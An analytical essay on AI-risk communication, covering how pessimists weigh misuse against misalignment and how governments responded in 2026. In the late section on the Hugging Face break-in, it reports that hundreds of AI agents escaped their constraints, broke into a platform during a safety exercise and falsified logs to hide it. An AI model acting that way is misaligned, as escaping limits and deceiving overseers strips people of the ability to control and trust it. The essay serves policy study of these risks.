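In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published its strategy for speaking to policymakers, their advisers and the public. It wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised its staff to be more diplomatic, avoid sounding strange and save their credibility. MIRI declined because it thought that plenty of organizations already took that approach, that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that governments would not do anything as drastic as a shutdown unless they heard the whole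 message.

MIRI described its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it", which would rule out misstatement. But it also chose this approach because it thought candour had the best chance of success. Since MIRI expected honesty and effectiveness to go together, its strategy doesn't show what it would do if it expected a truth to backfire.

If warnings about misuse do feed a race, the danger of misuse is a truth of that kind. MIRI's strategy doesn't discuss misuse or the risk of provoking a race, even where the subject might have come up naturally. For example, MIRI explained why it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Aschenbrenner had expected such demonstrations to help bring about a government project, which might lead a pessimist to avoid them. MIRI's only stated reasons were that the work didn't suit its strengths and that by the time anyone could demonstrate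 the abilities it feared most, it would be too late. It supported other people's demonstrations of lesser abilities.

MIRI did give bad actors some attention. Its stated policy aim was a halt until scientists understood these systems far better and developers could keep them away from malicious or careless people.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has explained more directly why he doesn't lead with misuse. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025 with a long online supplement. In the supplement, Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, answers people who think the worried should talk about lost jobs or bioterrorists instead of superintelligence. He gives four reasons for disagreeing:

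- It isn't honest, and listeners tend to notice when a speaker doesn't really care about the argument.
- It is probably unnecessary, because officials have responded well to frank conversations about superintelligence.
- Measures against bioterrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence, though the two problems overlap a little.
- There may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

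Soares doesn't say that officials who hear about terrorists will want to build AI faster. He also calls bioterrorism and job loss real problems in their own right. If he were keeping quiet about misuse for fear of a race, he might have left this argument out to hide that, but he also had a reason to include it, because it would have strengthened his case.

Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and MIRI have made no known public statement admitting that they avoided the topic of misuse because of how governments might react, or that they lowered a risk estimate for that reason. They have written and said a great deal, so one may still turn up. People who shape a message for its effect also have little reason to say so. In its recap of 2024, MIRI said that some of its communications work required discretion and that it was not yet discussing that work.

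Karnofsky, who had advised against spreading some warnings in isolation, publicly explained how he ordered his own claims. But he never said he had lowered an estimate.

People in this circle have admitted to a different omission. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people to say what they actually believe. In the long argument under his essay, one participant observed that many worried people wish AI development would stop, but tell outsiders that stopping is naive and that they would rather continue with safeguards. Another agreed that this was an easy mistake and said he had sometimes made it. He had been afraid that a campaign simply to "stop" could end in something worse, and compared it to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without controlling what replaced it. He said he would try to state the wish more consistently.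 He had left out part of his view because of its possible effect on policy, as the pessimists' critics suspect, but that part was not about misuse.

### Why a pessimist may honestly rank misuse low

Pessimists may say little about misuse because they expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe first. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, identifies its three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. If these premises are true, the builder's intentions make no difference, as Yudkowsky had said in 2023. Even the biological attack in one of the book's scenarios involves no human misuse. An AI acting on its own behalf releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people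 have to turn to the AI for cures.

Some invented numbers show how much of a ranking this can explain. Let *m* be the chance that misaligned AI takes over, and *h* the chance that people use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe if it doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophic misuse is then

(1 − *m*) × *h*

Suppose three people agree that *h* is 30% and disagree only about alignment.

| View of alignment | Misaligned AI takes over (*m*) | Catastrophic misuse if it doesn't (*h*) | Catastrophic misuse overall |
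|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| Undecided | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 30% | 3% |

The optimist ranks misuse well above misalignment, and the pessimist considers it thirty times less likely than misalignment. Neither is hiding anything, and they agree completely about what people would do with an AI they could control. An interviewer could test for this by asking the pessimist how likely misuse is overall and how likely it is if alignment succeeds. Answers of 3% and 30% would be consistent.

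Timing doesn't fully explain why pessimists rank misuse low, because terrorists might get help from systems much weaker than superintelligence. Amodei, for example, expected serious misuse before autonomous AI became a threat to humanity. A pessimist who ranks these earlier attacks low has to argue that they are unlikely or much less bad than extinction. The second argument is reasonable, since a pandemic could kill millions and still leave people to rebuild, but it is a judgement about value as well as a forecast.

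An honest ranking of risks can also be wrong. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the case for extinction depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Early misuse falls under the third. The Argument's reviewer, who accepts about half of the book's claims, did not become more certain after reading it that nobody could safely shape what an AI wants.

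### Misuse in MIRI's own study of the future

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the American national security community on behalf of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lists misuse as one of four core risks. The others are loss of control to AI, war between great powers, and a permanent bad regime such as a global dictatorship. The paper's definition of misuse includes accidents by careless people as well as deliberate attacks. If MIRI wanted to avoid drawing attention to misuse, its researchers would presumably have left it out of their advice to security officials.

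They then rated each risk in four possible futures. In the first, governments build an "off switch" and eventually halt advanced AI together. In the second, the United States runs a national project to build superintelligence first. In the third, governments leave companies mostly alone, as they do now. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed.

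| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings help to explain why a pessimist might worry about a warning that covers only misuse. On misuse alone, a national project rates as well as a halt and much better than the present arrangement, since a government can guard one project more easily than many companies. An official who had heard only about terrorists could reasonably choose the project, because the case for a halt over a project comes from the other three columns.

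Barnett and Scher published the misuse column anyway, alongside the other dangers. They called the national project reckless and used the danger of misuse as an argument against light regulation. They expected companies to release very capable models that anybody could download, which would help malicious people make biological weapons, and they doubted that defenders could keep up. To win allies for a halt, they also recommended the off switch to people who don't share their fears about misaligned AI, arguing that the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism.

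The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are not based on probabilities, so a "High" rating for both misuse and loss of control need not mean the two are equally likely. Elsewhere, Barnett and Scher call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, which ranks it first. They also note that the study reflects their team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole.

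### What private answers can reveal

Two surveys give some idea of what AI safety researchers say when their names won't appear beside their answers. Both took place several years before the arguments over *Situational Awareness*.

In May 2021 Bensinger sent about 117 people an informal two-question survey, reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, which Karnofsky cited later that year. Forty-four people replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because people did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The average answers were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

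He did not ask about misuse. One respondent pointed out that the people deploying an AI may want something bad, in which case the world could be better off if the AI ignored them. Taking the question literally would have lowered that person's second answer from 56% to 38%, so for this respondent at least, deployers' bad intentions were a large part of the problem.

Bensinger asked respondents for their names and removed them before publishing, so the answers were anonymous to readers but not to him. Outsiders therefore can't detect misstatement by comparing a person's reply with what that person told a journalist or a senator. Bensinger also warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that knowing he thought the risk was high might have swayed some of the answers.

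One of his predictions offers a slight hint about self-persuasion. In 2017 he guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the risk from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents in roughly that group did so. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as some evidence that his guess had been too high. A pessimist who talks mostly to other pessimists may easily overestimate how many others agree.

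A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* wondered why the answers were higher than estimates people had given publicly, and suggested that part of the reason could be that publicity favours lower estimates. If so, the public record understates how worried the field is about AI in general, but this would not show how the field divides that worry between misuse and misalignment.

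Carlier, Clarke and Schuett did ask about misuse. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and to say how likely each of several causes was. Three of the causes involved misaligned AI:

- a single superintelligence that takes over;
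- many systems that seek influence and then fail catastrophically;
- systems that pursue goals which are easy to measure but aren't what people care about.

The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse outside such a war. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five named causes fell between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The median respondent gave the three kinds of misaligned AI a combined 50%. Researchers therefore thought misuse was about as likely as any one kind of misalignment but much less likely than all three together. They rated their own certainty at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

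Opinions varied so widely that for every cause, including misuse, at least one person gave an answer of 70% or more. The pessimist and the optimist in the invented example would disagree this much without any distortion. They have the same opinion of how people would behave, but once a catastrophe has happened, the pessimist puts the chance that misuse caused it at about 3% (3 out of 93) and the optimist at about 73% (27 out of 37).

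The survey provides some evidence that attention was a poor guide to belief in 2020. The three researchers noted that the single superintelligence had received far more attention than the other causes, but the typical respondent thought it no more likely than misuse. Also, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. People who had persuaded themselves through repetition would have been more likely to raise it.

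These results cover a whole field, not just the pessimists within it, and no one has published a later survey of the same people that would show whether their rankings changed with their public messages. Scott Alexander's account of the 2025 quarrel over tone, on his newer blog Astral Codex Ten, fits self-persuasion somewhat better. He wrote that the moderates and MIRI both sincerely hold their positions, and that each side also happens to think its own message is better publicity. This could be because people came to believe whatever suited their strategy, or because they chose a strategy or an employer to match what they already believed. MIRI said in 2024 that it was looking for communications staff who already shared its perspective, so agreement among them is weak evidence on whether the work changed anyone's mind.

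### Talking about bioweapons because it sounds respectable

Soares thinks pessimists more often exaggerate their concern about misuse than play it down to avoid a race. He argued in *A case for courage* that many people whose real fear is superintelligence leave out misalignment and talk to officials about AI-assisted biological attacks, because they expect that subject to be better received. MIRI made the same complaint in 2024, writing that many people at other organizations agreed with it in private but watered down the message in public.

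Soares's best-known example is a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI might improve itself into a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares couldn't share all the details of such dinners, and one official's answer doesn't show how others would respond. But in this case, the official was readier to discuss misaligned AI than the people warning about it.

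Soares thought this caution was harmful as well as unnecessary. It can teach officials to worry about minor problems, and the speaker loses credibility if he says a year later that everyone may die. Listeners may also sense that something is wrong. His main example was SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed. Soares had advised the drafters, some of them his friends, to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to write rules strong enough for that danger. By his account, the bill ended up more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports. Senator Ted Cruz complained that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance complained that it would protect established companies from newcomers. Soares concluded that they had taken the bill for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, since people who expected extinction would be unlikely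 to ask for annual reports.

One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that the bill might have passed if it had been slightly weaker. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations. A critic in the discussion thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and asked who would have switched to supporting it, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the weak version. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. The critic also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, not because anyone had spoken bravely.

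Soares's other evidence was the reception of his book. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. That response is remarkable because alignment pessimists often expect such people to think only about rivals. But the group was tiny, and most of the elected officials and AI workers the two men approached declined to comment.

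Pessimists who warned officials about misalignment instead of misuse, such as bioweapons, would not necessarily have kept them from thinking about China. Vance turned to China even when he was considering loss of control. Shortly after he read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the development of superintelligence, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up enslaved by Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance was determined to race, but Soares was encouraged that he was at least discussing the real problem.

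Soares anticipated the objection that some people who warn about bioweapons mean exactly what they say. He bet that if the whole world already considered the race to superintelligence suicidal, these people would no longer want to deal with biological attacks first. He may be right about some of them, but a person who expects AI to give dangerous help with pathogens within two years and superintelligence in ten could sensibly put the nearer danger first. Soares offered no way to tell sincere warnings from tactical ones except by knowing the speakers.

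If some pessimists exaggerate the risk of misuse to sound respectable while others play it down to avoid a race, counting how often the field mentions bioweapons won't show what its members believe. Soares reports having watched friends exaggerate the risk for years, but nobody has produced a comparable account of people playing it down.

### Power grabs by people

A ranking based on alignment most easily hides one kind of misuse, a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think human takeover should count as a separate danger, and they list it beside AI takeover, new weapons and other challenges. They describe a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and the aligned AI solves every other problem. On that view,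 the risk that a company chief or president uses obedient AI to take over hardly features as a separate danger.

They give two reasons for not leaving such problems to a future superintelligence. Some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions will work only if people start early. For example, rivals might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to agree.

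They attribute the neglect to people believing that too much depends on alignment. They don't suggest that anyone kept quiet about coups for fear of provoking a race. They add that AI governance researchers have not been concerned only with misalignment, and Barnett and Scher's four core risks, which include dictatorship, support this.

The ranking still matters because the remedies can conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI, so that nobody can monopolize it. Barnett and Scher fear that spreading systems capable of AI research would multiply the number of developers and make a coordinated halt harder. Someone who understated the danger of coups when advising a government would therefore steer it towards Barnett and Scher's policy. Both pairs nevertheless give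 a government reasons to distrust a single national project, because warning about power grabs means naming the people in charge of the project as possible bad actors.

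## 2026: how governments responded to misuse and to uncontrolled AI agents

Anyone who warns about power grabs has to treat governments as possible bad actors, including those that buy AI from the person giving the warning. Dario Amodei did this in January 2026, while his company, Anthropic, was supplying AI to the American military. A month later, the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing two uses of its models. In July, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their limits and broke into another company's platform, and officials had to respond.

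### Amodei's three security dangers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. The country stands for millions of copies of an advanced AI working together. He thought a competent official would describe it to a head of state as the gravest national security threat in a century, possibly ever. Of the five dangers he listed, three concern security, and the other two are economic disruption and the side effects of very fast change.

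| Danger | Whom or what he fears | Main remedies he proposes | What it implies for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control ("autonomy risks") | The AI systems themselves | Alignment research, looking inside models, laws that make companies disclose risks | Take more time |
| Misuse for destruction | Disturbed loners and terrorists | Safeguards on models, screening of gene orders, perhaps binding rules and international agreement | Little either way |
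| Misuse for seizing power | First the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies | Keep chips from China, arm democracies with AI, forbid some uses at home | Democracies must stay ahead |

Amodei's list doesn't rank the risks. He wrote that people should probably worry substantially more about powerful actors using AI to seize control than about individuals using it to kill, but he didn't say how loss of control compared with either. He called misalignment a real risk but denied that it was inevitable or even probable by default. Someone with those beliefs can honestly give misuse more weight than an alignment pessimist does.

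Amodei argued against slowing down mainly because of China, and hardly at all because of terrorists. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. He also feared that AI would soon help build better AI, so a country with a small lead could keep extending it. He thought a slight moderation was possible at most. If democracies kept chips and chip-making equipment from autocracies for a few years, they could use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who had also wanted to use a lead for safety, Amodei did not propose a government project.

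He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thought bioweapons might be an exception because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He explained that mass killing has usually required both the wish to kill and rare skill, which few people have together, and that an AI that patiently guided an unskilled person through each step would remove the need for that skill. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas, and the company added filters that account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. He also cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

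The author treated terrorists as a reason for restraint and, in the same essay, a rival state as a reason to stay ahead. He also saw a danger in overreacting to terrorism, but he feared it could lead to a surveillance state, not a race.

### Replies to the essay

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects and was aimed at people who knew the basics and would listen to Amodei because of who he was. The essay made Mowshowitz slightly more positive about Anthropic.

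Others thought Amodei was encouraging the race he described. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticized him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself too. Amodei wanted democracies to match and outclass autocracies militarily, and a Chinese official could easily take that as a threat. The paper also argued that autocracy concerns a country's internal affairs and does not show that the country endangers others. This second argument is less persuasive, because Amodei had explained how a country with a monopoly on advanced AI could dominate countries without it, whatever its earlier intentions.

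Alignment researchers disagreed about how much a short lead would help. One, who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, thought it would still be about 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead, even on assumptions favourable to the company. Two or three years spent well on safety would reduce the risk a lot, but the researcher didn't expect that to happen. Security was also so weak that the most capable states could steal a model, which would end the lead before anyone could use it for safety work. The researcher thought governments could check and enforce an agreement to slow down, for example one in which both sides destroyed a large share of their computing power.

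Some pessimists were angrier. Amodei had called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and they replied that the same was true of his belief that China could never be persuaded to stop. In a related argument online, someone who had worked at MIRI for 13 years wrote that extreme caution about any message that could bring advanced AI sooner had constrained everything they wrote there. This is an unusually direct admission that fear of speeding up the AI race affects what alignment pessimists publish, though it concerned messages that might speed up AI in general and did not mention terrorists, bioweapons or misuse.

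### The Pentagon's ultimatum

According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to let the military use Claude without restrictions. If he refused, the Pentagon would cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to adapt Claude to the military's needs. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the same threats.

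Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) explained that Anthropic did not allow the military to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and enforced this through its contracts and safeguards in the models. But the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was willing to help with many other uses. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reported that Amodei told officials they could use Claude to automate missile defence.

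Amodei did not back down in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which began by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In the fuller text, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do.

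Each side described its position as a matter of national security. Amodei feared misuse by the government, and the Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that could limit what soldiers did. Neither argument was about terrorists or mainly about AI escaping control, although Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons were partly about reliability.

The threats also conflicted. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that the country needed Claude enough to compel its maker, while the supply chain label implied that Claude was too risky to use. President Biden had used the same act to make companies report on their training, and Hegseth now threatened to use it to overrule a company's safeguards. It was unclear whether he could. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that this depended on exactly what the government demanded,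 and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides.

### Comparing AI to nuclear weapons

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing AI as so powerful (quoted at length in Gruber, 2026). He reasoned that international law depends on power, and that a few weapons are strong enough to limit what even the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI is that powerful, he argued, a company that controls it is building a rival to the American military. He thought that unless Anthropic left decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

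Thompson acknowledged that existing models were nowhere near that powerful, so his argument was about where AI was heading. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), an unofficial summary of his views, he meant to describe how governments behave, not to endorse the Pentagon's conduct.

Other writers took up the comparison. *AI's Oppenheimer moment*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, asked what a government should do about an imaginary private company that had invented the atomic bomb and kept the power to switch it off. It did not treat the answer as obvious. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, described the dispute as a struggle over whether companies or states hold ultimate power. The journalist Nilay Patel called Thompson's column a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against letting corporations set defence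 policy. Gruber also noted that Congress, which is supposed to make such rules, had played no part.

These arguments support the fear that warnings invite state control, but they don't depend on the warnings being about misuse. Thompson's reasoning starts from how powerful AI will be, so it applies equally to a company that warns only about losing control of AI. Amodei had used the nuclear comparison himself, writing that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Officials who are told that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons can reasonably ask why a private company should have it.

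An alignment pessimist might not object to the government taking control, since Bensinger's proposed ban needs governments strong enough to overrule AI companies. But it matters whether a government uses that authority to stop dangerous development or to remove limits on its own use of AI, and the Pentagon was asking for fewer limits.

### The dispute in court

The government carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that it did so in March under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar its contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts.

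Anthropic won in California in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the label unlawful retaliation. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt that the company meant well, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing tasks the department considered necessary. Anthropic has challenged this ruling too.

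According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. Companies might then hesitate to build safeguards that the military could find inconvenient, which would be bad for people worried about misuse and for those worried about misalignment.

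The government did not nationalize Anthropic or take over its research, and ETV Bharat reported that the Pentagon had begun removing Claude from its systems. An administration trying to win a race to superintelligence at any cost would be unlikely to give up one of its leading models over contract terms. The dispute increased state pressure on the company but did not obviously speed up AI development.

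### After the Hugging Face break-in

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. The break-in seemed to support alignment pessimists' warnings. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), carrying an AFP report, describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints.

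Karnofsky had hoped that warnings about AI turning on its makers would encourage caution. The break-in gave officials a real, if limited, example of AI acting against its maker's wishes, and it made some politicians more cautious. Khaleej Times reported that voters were increasingly pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI, partly because of concerns about jobs, and that the incidents added to this pressure.

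President Trump continued to resist tighter regulation. He argued that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with bad actors who misused AI. Treating misuse as a matter for law enforcement is almost the opposite of the feared reaction, in which the threat of terrorists using AI becomes a reason to develop it faster.

Restricting who can use a model helps against misuse but does little about an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it. Governments need developers to tell them quickly about such an escape, because the developer may be the only one who knows where the agent came from. In the autumn, American officials focused on incident reporting, both at home and with China.

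### The September summit with China

Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

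In this case, a warning about misuse gave two rival countries a reason to talk. As Amodei had pointed out, neither wants terrorists to have a new pathogen. Neither wants an uncontrolled AI agent in its hospitals or power stations, either. Sears had hoped that governments would treat such dangers as threats to everyone, but the two countries' shared interest in protecting themselves was enough to start this conversation.

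It's harder to say how much the security language contributed. The summit also produced an agreement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce, so the AI talks may have been partly a by-product of better trade relations. According to Yeni Şafak, a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations at the centre of it, while the American side kept stressing its lead.

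The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the United States and China to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason to send a warning would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought an incident affecting control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up.

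An incident channel lets a government explain that an attack was an accident before the other side retaliates. An invented example shows how much that can help. AI agents from one country break into important systems in another ten times, eight times by accident and twice in deliberate attacks. Without a channel, the victim would put the chance that any one break-in was deliberate at 20%. With a channel, the sending country promptly reports six of the accidents, never learns of the other two, and falsely reports one of the deliberate attacks as an accident.

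| What the victim hears | Accidents | Deliberate attacks | Chance that the break-in was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was an accident" | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 33% |

A report lowers suspicion only from 20% to 14%, because the sending government sometimes lies, and silence raises suspicion. If the government never lied, a report would lower suspicion to zero, but silence would raise it to 50%. That would be dangerous if the government were silent only because its companies had not told it about an accident. This is why Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

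A channel like this could prevent a war started by mistake, but it doesn't slow either country in the AI race.

### "The risk of not being first"

Within ten days of the summit, executives of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times. On 29 September he also signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The order covers official letters, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

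The change of name could cause confusion, because an official reading about "super intelligence" in a government report can no longer tell whether it means a customer-service chatbot or the system Bensinger wants to prohibit. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, was soon calling Hugging Face a "SI platform".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Trump told them to keep America ahead in super intelligence and protect Americans' interests. They had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government.

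Clayton, the head of American intelligence, gave the reasoning behind it in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Khaleej Times. He said that "the risk of not being first is high", that it increased the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. This is very close to the reaction Karnofsky had feared from security officials, that if AI is dangerous then their own country has to build it first. The interview came less than three months after AI agents had shown that their makers couldn't always control them.

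Clayton named adversaries, though, not terrorists or careless users. His remarks also followed the kind of incident that was supposed to make officials careful. An alignment pessimist who had talked only about loss of control could still have gotten this answer. That counts against staying silent about misuse, at least with an administration that already wants to lead.

The incidents probably didn't create the government's wish to stay ahead in AI. Clayton said the president had asked for a group that would keep the country ahead, and the administration had been promising American dominance in AI since early 2025. The break-in seems not to have changed that goal, but this doesn't mean it caused a race. If the warnings had pushed the government into a crash programme, it would probably have taken over laboratories or paid for a national project, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. According to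 Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the new force is not an AI research laboratory. The accord left the companies to police themselves.

Putting the intelligence chief in charge still makes national security the starting point for questions that also concern jobs, consumers and science. Including the consumer protection chief balances this a little, as does Trump's instruction to consult religious groups and public interest organizations. But the force's first purpose is to stay ahead, so its report is unlikely to recommend slowing down.

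### The talks in November

Bessent described the dialogue with China in a speech in New York on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he wanted both countries to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, but warned them to have no illusions about their differences. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

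Testing models before release goes further than a hotline. It could help with both misuse and misalignment, since the same tests can check whether a model helps to make a pathogen and whether it deceives its testers. A government that shares its testing methods reveals little about how to build a stronger model. Neither country would have to trust the other's intentions, though both would have to trust that the tests were real.

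The talks suggest that warning officials about misuse can lead to cooperation when the warning names a danger that both countries face. The Trump administration pursued both that cooperation and American primacy. According to HeadTopics, Trump agreed to the alert system with Xi in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

How well the channel works will depend partly on Clayton's force, which Townhall says will also review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches and other failures. The force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027. If the force leaves companies free to decide which incidents to disclose, the United States will be able to warn China only about those they report.
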